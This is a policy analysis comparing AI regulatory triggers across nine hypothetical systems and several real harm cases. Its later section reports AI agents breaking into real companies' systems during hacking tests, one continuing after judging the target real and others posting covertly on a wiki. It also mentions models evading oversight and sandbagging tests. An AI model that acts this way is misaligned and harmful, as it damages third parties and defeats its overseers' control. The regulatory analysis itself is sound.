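This is a good reply to part of the objection. Companies built today's assistants when no law made it expensive to combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. If RT-3 applied, some companies would sell narrower agents or chatbots that can't act, and the tier might soon contain few products. Similarly, a ban on lead paint would not be a bad law just because most paint contained lead when the ban passed.

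The reply works only if the combination is dangerous enough to justify the duties. Anthropic found that the vast majority of its customers' agent actions were low-risk, which counts against treating all such agents alike. But an average is little help in judging the risk of loss of control, because a single case could matter more than a million harmless edits. The Hugging Face breach is better evidence for the institute's concern.

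Even if the institute is right about the danger, the tiers lose some of their value. A simple ban on general, expert agents would have much the same effect as RT-3 without requiring a count. If regulators instead planned to approve many of these agents, they would need a criterion other than autonomy, perhaps permissions or the number of users, to decide which to examine first.

### Do other triggers hold up better?

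A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year, but legislators can correct this by changing one number. They can't adjust "significant human oversight" the same way until they choose a measure for it.

Triggers based on use have a similar weakness because a general agent can be put to any listed use. Nannini and colleagues describe a customer service agent that answers questions and processes refunds. The AI Act normally imposes only transparency duties for such an agent, but it becomes high-risk if a company uses it in credit or insurance decisions. Before anyone uses a general agent, its category depends largely on which uses its provider has excluded. The list of uses still separates deployments, though, because most companies that use agents don't use them to decide who gets a loan.

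The spread of agents has less effect on thresholds for developer size and reach. Most companies will never have $500 million in revenue, and most services will never have 45 million monthly users in the EU, even if they all offer agents.

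## How would the same nine AI systems be classified under each scheme?

The schemes disagree about most AI systems. A simple program that ranks CVs can be in the lowest tier based on autonomy and still be high-risk in the EU. A chatbot and a coding agent that run on one model have the same duties under laws based on training compute, but different tiers under the proposal from the Future of Life Institute. The nine systems below are invented, though most resemble real products, and their classification depends on these assumed facts:

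1. **Protein predictor.** A narrow model predicts the shapes of proteins for university laboratories, better than any person could. Training it took 5 × 10^22 FLOP. AlphaFold is the best-known real example.
2. **CV tool.** A small model, trained with 10^21 FLOP, ranks job applicants less accurately than an experienced recruiter would. A recruiter makes the final choice.
3. **Frontier chatbot.** A model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP answers questions in text and has no tools. Its developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue and 40,000 registered business users in the EU.
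4. **Coding agent.** The same developer connects the same model to a code terminal and sells it to programmers, who can let it work for hours without approving anything.
5. **Open-weight agent.** A developer with $50 million in revenue trains a general model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and lets anyone download its parameters. Somebody connects it to a browser and a terminal and leaves it running for days.
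6. **Trading bot.** A hedge fund with $2 billion in revenue uses a narrow model that buys and sells shares without asking anyone. Staff can switch it off.
7. **Companion chatbot.** A company with $200 million in revenue licenses the model behind the frontier chatbot and turns it into a virtual friend. It speaks as well as writes, never searches the web, and has 50 million monthly users in the EU.
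8. **Scan software.** A narrow model moves suspected strokes to the top of the radiologists' queue in 40 hospitals. A radiologist still reads every scan.
9. **Internal research model.** The frontier chatbot's developer trains a newer model with 8 × 10^26 FLOP and keeps it inside the company, where thousands of copies write code and run experiments for the next model.

The table assumes all the rules are in force, although New York's RAISE Act starts in January 2027 and the EU's high-risk duties start later. "Depends" means the answer depends on facts the list doesn't give. "Disputed" means the rule has more than one reasonable reading.

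| System | Future of Life Institute tier | Kazakhstan's autonomy level | EU use category | EU systemic-risk tier | SB 53 and RAISE | Reach rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Protein predictor | RT-1 | Low | None | No | No | None |
| 2. CV tool | RT-0 | Low (disputed) | High-risk | No | No | None |
| 3. Frontier chatbot | RT-2 (disputed) | Low | Transparency, or high-risk (depends) | Yes | Yes, large developer | EU presumption of high market impact |
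| 4. Coding agent | RT-3 | Medium (depends) | Transparency | Yes | Yes, large developer | EU presumption of high market impact |
| 5. Open-weight agent | RT-2 or RT-3 (depends) | Medium or high (depends) | Depends on the task | No, unless designated | No | Unknown number of users |
| 6. Trading bot | RT-1 or RT-2 (depends) | Medium or high (disputed) | None | No | No | None |
| 7. Companion chatbot | RT-2 | Low (disputed) | Transparency, or stricter (depends) | Model's developer only | Model's developer only | DSA disputed, California's marking duty applies |
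| 8. Scan software | RT-0 or RT-1 (depends) | Low or medium (disputed) | High-risk | No | No | None |
| 9. Internal research model | RT-3, or RT-4 (depends) | Medium (depends) | None | Disputed | Partly | None |

The last column leaves out South Korea's user threshold, which only requires a foreign company to appoint a local representative.

### The CV tool, the protein predictor and the scan software

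The Future of Life Institute would require a government safety audit for the protein predictor and nothing for the CV tool. The predictor passes the intelligence test because it is better than human experts at its one task. The CV tool fails all three tests because it is narrow, leaves the choice to a recruiter, and isn't very good. The EU treats the CV tool more strictly than the predictor, because its high-risk list includes hiring but not protein research.

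The EU's order makes more sense for job applicants, since a poor ranking can keep somebody from getting a job. The institute's order is easier to defend for catastrophic risks, because knowledge of proteins could help someone design a toxin.

Training compute identifies neither system at the thresholds now in use. Epoch AI searched in 2025 for models above 10^25 FLOP and found no publicly disclosed biology model that large. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, it was 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of California's threshold. The protein predictor would have been just below it. Epoch AI found that the largest protein language models, which learn to generate sequences, use about ten times as much compute as specialised predictors,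 so a model of that kind would have been above it. A lower threshold for one field combines a compute trigger with a use trigger, and it could have caught some models that only the first column of the table catches.

The CV tool's autonomy level under Kazakhstan's law is disputed. A system has low autonomy only if a person "always" makes the final choice, but the software in effect rejects any applicant whose file the recruiter never opens. Those rejections could put the tool in the medium level, since the recruiter can still go back and open the unopened files.

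Similarly, the scan software has low autonomy if it recommends a new order for the queue, and medium autonomy if it decides the order but the radiologist can reverse it. Neither level brings any duties, so the hospital would care more about Kazakhstan's separate risk classes. A system is high-risk there if its failure could have serious consequences for people's lives. Because a missed stroke can kill, the hospital could hardly rule that out.

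The EU treats the scan software as high-risk because medical devices in its class need an independent check. The software may also qualify because the high-risk list includes emergency patient triage. The institute's tiers place it in RT-1 if it spots strokes as well as an expert and in RT-0, which has looser rules, if it doesn't, whereas a hospital would want the tighter rules for the less accurate product.

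### The trading bot

The trading bot shows the widest gap between autonomy and legal duties. Its strong autonomy puts it in RT-1, or in RT-2 if it trades as well as an expert. Its autonomy may also be high under Kazakhstan's scheme, because the fund usually can't take back a completed trade. The fund could argue that it can cancel the effect of a purchase by selling the shares, which would make the level medium.

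The EU AI Act requires almost nothing of the bot, because trading isn't among the listed uses and the bot neither talks to people nor generates content for them. The fund's $2 billion in revenue makes no difference in California or New York, because the fund has not trained a frontier model. EU securities law, however, has its own rules for algorithmic trading. A general AI law can reasonably leave out a system that a specialised regulator already supervises.

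### One model sold as a chatbot and as an agent

The EU's systemic-risk tier and the state laws treat the frontier chatbot and the coding agent alike, because both products run on the same model. The institute puts the chatbot in RT-2 and the agent in RT-3, where the developer needs government approval before training the model.

In practice the two tiers would be harder to keep apart, because the developer trains the model only once. If it plans to sell an agent at any point, it needs approval before that training run, whatever else it sells. A developer that planned only a chatbot could train its model under the lighter rules and give it a terminal a year later. The institute does not explain whether the developer would then need approval for training it had already done. Aguirre's version mostly avoids this problem by counting what a system can easily be made to do. That would probably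 put the chatbot in RT-3 as well, which is why its cell is disputed.

Chatbots without tools are also becoming unusual. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists computer use, web browsing and software engineering among the things the model does best. A chatbot that runs on such a model but cannot act is a restricted version of an agent.

The EU's use category separates the two products differently. The developer advertises the coding agent to programmers, and programming isn't on the high-risk list. It advertises the chatbot for almost any use, so the chatbot could be high-risk unless the developer consistently excludes hiring and the other listed uses. The chatbot may therefore have heavier duties than the coding agent, even though it is less autonomous.

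The state laws fully cover both products only because their model used more than 10^26 FLOP, and some leading models may not have. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, relays a statement by Anthropic that its frontier models have mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the initial run. In a comment on the post, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic was describing most of the Claude models it released in 2026, so its largest models could still have used more. Nesov guesses that Claude Opus versions 4.5 to 4.8 were below the threshold.

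Suppose the chatbot ran on a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would still be a large frontier developer if it had trained any other model above the threshold, but its safety framework and release reports would not have to cover the model its customers used. The EU's tier would still include that model, because the EU's threshold is one-tenth as high.

### An open model that runs unattended

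The open-weight agent has strong autonomy and generality, but its 8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute is below every compute threshold. It is just under the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of California's. A richer developer wouldn't change this. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, a real open-weight model, took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI. It would not count as a frontier model under SB 53, even though Alibaba's revenue is far above $500 million.

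A regulator might also have trouble telling which side of the EU threshold such a model was on. Epoch AI sometimes estimates training compute from test scores, and it checked this method on models whose true compute it knew. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. Across all the models, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. That is accurate enough to tell a small model from a huge one, but not to tell whether a model at 80 percent of the threshold is below it.

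Open models can already do serious damage without supervision. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the company Z.ai, hacked six versions of the Firefox browser by itself for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out how to attack the flaws they repaired. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts GLM-5.3 six or seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability.

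GLM-5.3 may have used more compute than the model in this example, but developers need less compute each year to reach a given ability, so a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP will probably match its ability soon. Evidence of actual harm is weaker. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that US adults were no more likely to face cyber incidents than when Claude Fable 5, a leading closed model, was launched. This is reassuring for individuals but provides little evidence about attacks on companies.

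The institute's tiers cover this agent. It scores two for autonomy and generality, and three if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks. It is much less clear who would carry out the duties. The developer released a model with no tools, and the person who made it autonomous may be a hobbyist who is unaware of RT-3 and couldn't produce a mathematical proof about a neural network. Aguirre's wording would place the duties on the developer, who could be found. But the institute wants approval from every country where people can use a system, which for an open model means every country.

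In Kazakhstan, the agent's level would depend on what it does. Its operator can restore a file it edited, which suggests medium autonomy, but can't recall an email it sent. The general duty to keep continuous control of an AI system would matter more than the level, because an operator who leaves an agent alone for days may be breaching that duty. The EU's use category also depends on the task. The agent is high-risk if its operator uses it to decide who gets a loan, but not if it only tests the operator's own website. Nobody knows how many people run the model, so rules based on reach are of little use.

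### A companion with 50 million users

The companion chatbot has more than enough users for the top tier of the Digital Services Act, which starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. But that tier covers only online platforms and search engines, and the chatbot may not count as either. If the company added web search, it might face independent audits and have to assess risks to minors, duties that suit a companion chatbot at least as well as a search engine.

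The companion company has no duties under the state laws because, as CSIS points out, SB 53 and RAISE impose obligations only on model developers. The EU's systemic-risk tier doesn't cover it either. The model's developer has to consider harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, but it may not know how the companion company has instructed the model. A model that is harmless as a homework helper could become manipulative if a company instructs it to keep lonely people talking for as long as possible.

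The institute would put the companion in RT-2, the same tier as the frontier chatbot, because it is general and expert but only talks. Yet the companion poses a much greater risk of emotional dependence. Its level under Kazakhstan's scheme is disputed because it is hard to say which decision the companion makes. Its autonomy is low if it only makes suggestions to its user, but at least medium if choosing what to say next counts as a decision. Some lawyers make the same argument for a shop's recommendation feed.

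The EU's use categories come closest to addressing the real concern about the companion. It must make clear that it is a machine, and it is illegal if it manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways the AI Act prohibits. It could also count as high-risk if it detects from a user's voice that they are sad, because emotion recognition is on the high-risk list. In Kazakhstan, the same feature would be illegal without the user's consent.

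California's AI Transparency Act adds a duty to mark the companion's artificial voice if Californians can use the product. The state also regulates companion chatbots directly. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists them among the subjects that state laws already address. A law written for one type of product applies whether or not that product resembles a search engine.

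### A model that never leaves the company

The internal research model has no customers, so reach rules don't apply, and none of its uses are on the EU's high-risk list. Whether it falls in the EU's systemic-risk tier is disputed. Recital 97 of the AI Act excludes a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, as long as these are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. The developer could argue that research is an internal process, but the European Commission could answer that research is essential to the resulting product.

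SB 53 covers part of the risk. In the text that AGORA reproduces, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so the developer doesn't have to publish a release report for a model it only uses internally. It can also give outside testers access without deploying the model, because the definition excludes access that is mainly for development or evaluation.

The developer's safety framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. The developer regularly sends the state summaries of internal risk, which are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. New York also requires its disclosure statement if the developer trains or runs the model in that state, even without releasing it.

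Under these rules, officials receive the company's own assessment of its model, but nobody else has to check it. The state might not learn of an accident either. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the breach in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Like the internal research model, those models had no customers at the time.

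Outsiders can check how much AI speeds up a company's research, but so far only if the company cooperates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this at Anthropic, which now develops AI about twice as fast as it did a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Anthropic gave METR a high level of access but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from the public, but not from a regulator that can protect secrets.

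The institute's tiers are the strictest here. Agents that carry out research by themselves would be in RT-3, so a government would have to approve the developer's safety plan before training, even if the developer never releases the model. Kazakhstan's law would probably classify the agents as having medium autonomy, since engineers can undo changes to code. The law would attach no duty to that level.

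California may soon go further, though the proposals are not yet law. In November 2026, experts advising the Governor recommended independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, which would include models that stay inside a company. They also want the state to be able to cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

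A cap of that kind would be an autonomy trigger, and companies could get around it, as they could other autonomy triggers, by keeping a human nominally involved. For example, thousands of copies of the internal research model could do nearly all the work on its successor while an employee approved the plan once a week. A regulator would do better to measure how much of the work people still do. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish figures on how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

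### Would the 10^27 FLOP cap ban current models?

The institute's top tier, RT-4, bans any system that took more than 10^27 FLOP to train. The table below compares several models with that limit. The figures for Claude Fable 5.0 and Anthropic's next large run are Nesov's guesses from December 2026, and the others are Epoch AI's estimates from 2025.

| Model | Training compute in FLOP | Share of the cap |
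|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 2 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 6 percent |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 15 percent |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | 3 × 10^26 | 30 percent |
| Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 percent |
| Anthropic's next large run | 1.5 × 10^27 | 150 percent |

On these figures, the cap would not ban any of the released models, but it could stop the next generation. Nesov expects Anthropic's larger run in January 2027. The estimate of its compute is very uncertain, since Nesov previously expected a leading model of 2027 to take 6 × 10^27 FLOP, four times the current estimate. Part of the uncertainty comes from the chips, because training with less precise numbers about doubles the operations per second on older chips and multiplies them by 4.4 on Nvidia's new Rubin chips. An inspector who knew only how many chips a company had used, and for how long, could therefore misjudge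 the compute by a factor of four and be wrong about whether the company had broken the limit.

The number of very large models is growing quickly. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch's trend implies about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. Anthropic's statement about its own models suggests that the true number may be lower, because some developers have improved their models without using much more compute.

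The internal research model took 8 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is below the cap, but two of Aguirre's accounting rules could still ban it or its successor. If it wrote the training data for a successor that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP by itself, the first rule would count both models' training, and the successor's total of 1.1 × 10^27 would be over the cap. Under the second rule, the thousands of copies count as one system if they pass their results to one another. Together they would exceed the limit on computation while running if they used more than about 100,000 H100 chips.

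A fixed cap also permits more capable models as training methods improve. Nesov estimates that methods from 2026 could let a developer reach the same capability with about a third of the compute. If so, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with about 10^26 FLOP, a tenth of what the cap allows.

Some leading developers are considering a limit that would take better methods into account. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its initial training. A company would promise not to pass each limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's loss figures, but warned that the measure has drawbacks as a basis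 for limits. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models could therefore have the same loss even if one could only chat and the other could do research alone for days.

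## Which risks does each trigger catch or miss, and would combining them help?

No single trigger would have caught all five of the harms in this section. Some happened even though the companies were already large enough to have duties. A law can fail because its trigger misses the system, because its duties do too little about the harm, or because nobody enforces it. A better trigger fixes only the first of these problems. Combining triggers catches more harms if meeting any one of them is enough to impose duties, but companies then have more rules to follow and sometimes must do the same work twice.

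### Agents that broke into real systems during tests

In 2026, agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it had identified them as real. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one, Claude Opus 4.7 kept attacking after concluding in its reasoning that the target was real. In another, a newer research model stopped.

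OpenAI's case did more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the breach to a research model that the company never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI employees had noticed in late May that models were getting online, and staff let the test continue after an alert on 27 June.

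The research model was about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship at the time, so it was presumably above the EU's compute threshold. The duties that apply above that threshold fit the harm well, since they include reducing the risk of losing control of a model. But The Next Web argues that they apply only once a model is on the market. The European Commission disagrees, and told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, replied in the same article that the AI Act is product legislation, which makes its use against unreleased models uncertain.

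The Commission's reading works best for a model that its developer later sells. A model that stays in the laboratory is harder to cover, because Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines that as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose, which hardly fits an accidental escape. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four possible legal routes to covering models used only internally, and the objections to each. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that such models are exempt. OpenAI has less basis for relying on the exclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the breach, if that model was already on sale.

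This is a dispute about the Act's scope, and lowering the compute threshold wouldn't settle it. Other problems came from enforcement. The Commission had no power to fine these companies until 2 August, after the break-ins. According to Soares, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report about another escape, in May, involving the software service RubyGems. If the report was required, the trigger worked and the company didn't comply.

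OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as a message board, writing about 18,000 posts over two months, and the incident exposed a gap in the reporting duties. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code of Practice gives companies five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm, but sets no clear deadline for misbehaviour that harms nobody. Outside researchers discovered the posts, and a duty to report does little good if the company hasn't noticed the incident.

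The American laws have a similar gap. The three companies are large enough to fall under SB 53, but its definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Tyler Johnston, who founded a group that monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events". Two members of Congress cited the Hugging Face breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, but their bill was drafted before the breach became public and would not cover one like it. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require reports only of events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing".

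The Future of Life Institute's tiers would have put these agents in RT-3, where a government must approve the developer's safety plan before training. That is early enough, but the regulator would have had to ask how the company isolates its tests. It would also have had to look at outside testers, because a separate firm, Irregular, ran the tests in which Gemini and Claude got online.

### Attacks with cheap open models

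The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. They used old methods, but their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent.

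The EU's compute threshold covers the largest open models, so their developers must assess the risk of cyberattacks. It misses many other open models, such as DeepSeek-V3, which took about a third as much compute as the threshold. Even when the threshold applies, the Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model but can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. But when someone resells access to a model, the developer still runs it and can cut off the reseller if it notices.

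An autonomy tier could cover an agent that a criminal builds from an open model, but the criminal won't register it. The agency added that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This suggests that duties for potential victims would do more good. The EU's NIS2 directive already requires security measures from many organisations in fields such as energy and health, whatever software an attacker uses. *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity* also promised to help the people who maintain important open-source software fix its most serious vulnerabilities.

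Better defences will matter more as open models improve. OpenAI expects some of them to match the hacking ability of its research model soon.

### Hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and every one turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, because its software allegedly took part in their decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In May 2025 she let the age claims proceed as a collective action, but neither ruling found that the software had discriminated.

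*Mobley v. Workday* was brought under ordinary civil rights laws, which apply to hiring with or without AI. A company can't escape them by keeping its model small or adding a nominal human reviewer. But they work mainly after the harm is done, and a rejected applicant usually can't see how the software ranked other applicants.

Only a trigger based on use clearly covers such software in advance. The EU will require providers of hiring tools to look for bias in their data, which addresses the alleged harm directly, but this requirement doesn't apply until December 2027. Some deployers will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, and Uuk reports that the Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027. This duty applies mainly to public bodies and providers of public services, so most private employers won't have to do an assessment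 for hiring.

New York City's hiring law shows how hard it can be to tell a bad trigger from weak enforcement. Since 2023, the city has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use software that substantially assists or replaces a hiring decision. Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found audits from only 18. The others may have been breaking the law, but employers decide for themselves whether their software has enough influence to count, so many may have been exempt.

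### Companion chatbots

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, and they agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had caused his death. Research on whether chatbots harm their users is also inconclusive. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025), a four-week experiment with 981 people, found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

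When Setzer died, neither California nor the EU had rules for companion chatbots in force. A reach threshold as high as the Digital Services Act's would have missed Character.AI, which had about 20 million monthly users worldwide. Its model was also probably trained with well under 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots of any size. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and every three hours they must remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties fit the harm much better than a general risk assessment would.

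SB 243 also avoids a weakness of the EU's high-risk list, because a company can't escape the law simply by calling its chatbot a productivity tool. The law covers any chatbot *capable* of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. That breadth matters because people confide in general assistants too. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, which followed his long conversations with ChatGPT.

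### Expert advice on biological weapons

No publicly known biological attack has depended on AI, so the evidence comes from tests. In *Virology Capabilities Test*, Götting and colleagues (2025) gave expert virologists difficult questions in their own specialities. The experts got 22.1 percent right on average, while OpenAI's o3 got 43.8 percent on the full test.

Someone who knows the answers may still be unable to do the laboratory work. In a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Only 5.2 percent of those with AI help completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be chance. The trial is good evidence about novices using models from mid-2025, but weaker evidence about today's models or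 about trained biologists who need advice on one difficult step.

An autonomy test doesn't help here, because a person does the work. The Future of Life Institute's tiers would still put an expert chatbot in RT-2 for its generality and intelligence, and that tier's required limit on the risk of major harm suits this danger. A compute threshold also covers the models likely to have such knowledge first. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess the risk from weapons of mass destruction.

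SB 53 counts expert-level help with such weapons as a catastrophic risk, but a California State Assembly analysis lists an exemption for information that a public source offers in substantially the same form. Without that exemption, a model that quoted a textbook could count as dangerous. The exemption shouldn't cover a model's diagnosis of what went wrong in someone's experiment, even if every fact it uses is public, because no public source gives that advice in the same form.

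### Which triggers would have applied?

The table rates only the triggers, not the duties or their enforcement. "Developer size" means the combination of compute and revenue that California, New York and Illinois use as a trigger.

| Harm | Autonomy and generality | Use | Training compute | Developer size | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins during tests | Catches: expert general agents are in RT-3 | Misses: a test has no customer or listed use | Catches: the models are large, though EU scope is disputed | Catches: the developers are large | Misses: no outside users |
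| Attacks with open models | Partly: covers agents, but criminals won't register them | Misses: nobody sells a model for this purpose | Partly: misses capable smaller models | Partly: misses models below 10^26 FLOP | Misses: nobody can count the users |
| Unfair hiring | Mostly misses: the software can be narrow and only recommend | Catches: hiring is a listed use | Misses: a small model is enough | Misses: the vendor need not train a frontier model | Misses: applicants aren't users |
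| Harm from companions | Partly: covers general models, but dependence needs no autonomy | Catches: if the law covers companions | Partly: covers only large underlying models | Partly: misses companies that license a model | Partly: misses smaller services |
| Weapons advice | Partly: counts expertise, but autonomy is irrelevant | Misses: no lawful product has this purpose | Partly: misses later, cheaper models | Partly: misses rich laboratories with little revenue | Misses: one user is enough |

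The use and training compute triggers complement each other best. Use covers the hiring and companion cases, where the model can be small, and compute covers the largest models before they are put to any use. Autonomy works best for the break-ins, but compute and developer size would also have identified the developers in those cases.

### A cheap filter followed by tests

A regulator could use compute to choose which models to test, and put heavy duties only on those with dangerous abilities. Suppose 20 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and the compute filter selects 100 models, including 16 of the dangerous ones. The test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of harmless ones.

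| Method | Models tested | Models with heavy duties | Dangerous models among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 0 | 100 | 16 |
| Test every model | 1,000 | 116 | 18 |
| Filter, then test | 100 | About 23 | About 14 |

Using both steps spares most of the harmless models and needs a tenth of the testing. But it misses six dangerous models, more than either method alone, because a model is caught only if it exceeds the filter's threshold and fails the test. The EU partly avoids this problem by letting the Commission designate models below its threshold.

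This design suits weapons advice, because a test can measure what a model knows without giving it tools. It is riskier for hacking, because the agents in all three companies' incidents escaped during hacking tests. Duties to isolate and monitor a model would therefore have to start at the filter, before anyone tests it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the test, so a government laboratory should run some tests with its own questions.

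### Autonomy as an extra factor within a use category

A law could give every hiring tool the same basic duties, then add more for tools that reject applicants without a human decision. For example, the employer might have to review a random sample of rejected applications each month. Such a review could help in cases like Mobley's, where the rejection came overnight.

Combining the triggers works only if autonomy adds duties and never removes the basic ones. Adding a nominal human reviewer would then avoid only the extra duties, and less would depend on what counts as a human decision.

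Faroldi proposes a separate method of assessing risk for agents, and this method could supply the extra duties. The regulator or provider would list things an agent must never do, then add up the probabilities that it will do them. If a refund agent has a 2 percent chance each month of exceeding its spending limit and a 0.1 percent chance of deleting customer records, its score is 0.02 + 0.001 = 0.021. Deleting the records may be far worse, so a regulator would probably want to give it more weight. The method also works only for agents in confined settings.

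Making autonomy an extra factor adds little complexity. But it doesn't bring any new systems under the law, so it wouldn't cover a dangerous research model with no listed use.

### Separate tiers side by side

The EU has separate tiers for use, training compute and reach, and any one of them can impose duties. This covers more of the five harms than a single tier could, and it is harder to evade. For example, a developer that excludes hiring from its agent's intended purpose can avoid the high-risk category, but its model stays in the systemic-risk tier. No tier applies to a moderately popular AI companion that runs on a small model, though the EU's ban on manipulation could still cover it.

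Combining triggers creates overlapping duties. ChatGPT is now regulated as a search engine, its underlying models are regulated because of their training compute, and a company that uses it for hiring may take on further duties. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since a safety test of a model doesn't check whether an employer's shortlist is fair. It becomes double regulation when a company has to do the same work twice. The clearest example is reporting, because a serious incident could require separate reports to New York, Illinois, California and the EU, each with its own deadline and definition of a reportable incident. Governments could keep all their triggers and still reduce this burden by accepting one another's forms.

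For a small business, the many state laws related to AI are more likely to matter than a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* counts more than 100 such laws in 38 states in the year before SB 53, most of them about consumer protection and bias. People in the American debate often treat the number of laws as the problem, and Meta, Google and OpenAI have complained about the burden of state rules.

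Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 because it requires disclosure and incident reports instead of approval, which leaves companies room to experiment and gives legislators information for later laws. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that disclosure can't block a dangerous release and that the law doesn't require real-time monitoring. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident undermines the case for a narrow law, which depends on legislators getting that information. The law could require reports of escapes that injure nobody without becoming much more burdensome.

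### Tiers based on expected harm

A more radical option is to stop using proxies and sort systems by how likely they are to cause harm and how bad that harm would be. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) developed this idea after a meeting of experts at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. In its example, society might accept a 1 percent chance of serious harm but not 5 percent, and an 85 percent chance of minor harm but not 95 percent. Each tier would have its own safeguards, and a system whose risk stayed unacceptable even with them would not go on sale.

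The method of assessment would depend on the risk:

- **Numbers**, where good data exist. Cybersecurity is a candidate, because organisations already report attacks and small ones usually come before large ones.
- **Scenarios**, where numbers would be too uncertain. Assessors would describe a harmful outcome in advance and treat its partial appearance as a lower tier.
- **Capabilities**, where even scenarios are impossible.

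Caputo and colleagues also want a safety buffer that grows with uncertainty and with the severity of the tier. Suppose a tier starts at a 1 percent yearly chance of serious harm and a developer estimates 0.6 percent. If the estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the true figure could be as high as 1.8 percent, so the system would go in the higher tier.

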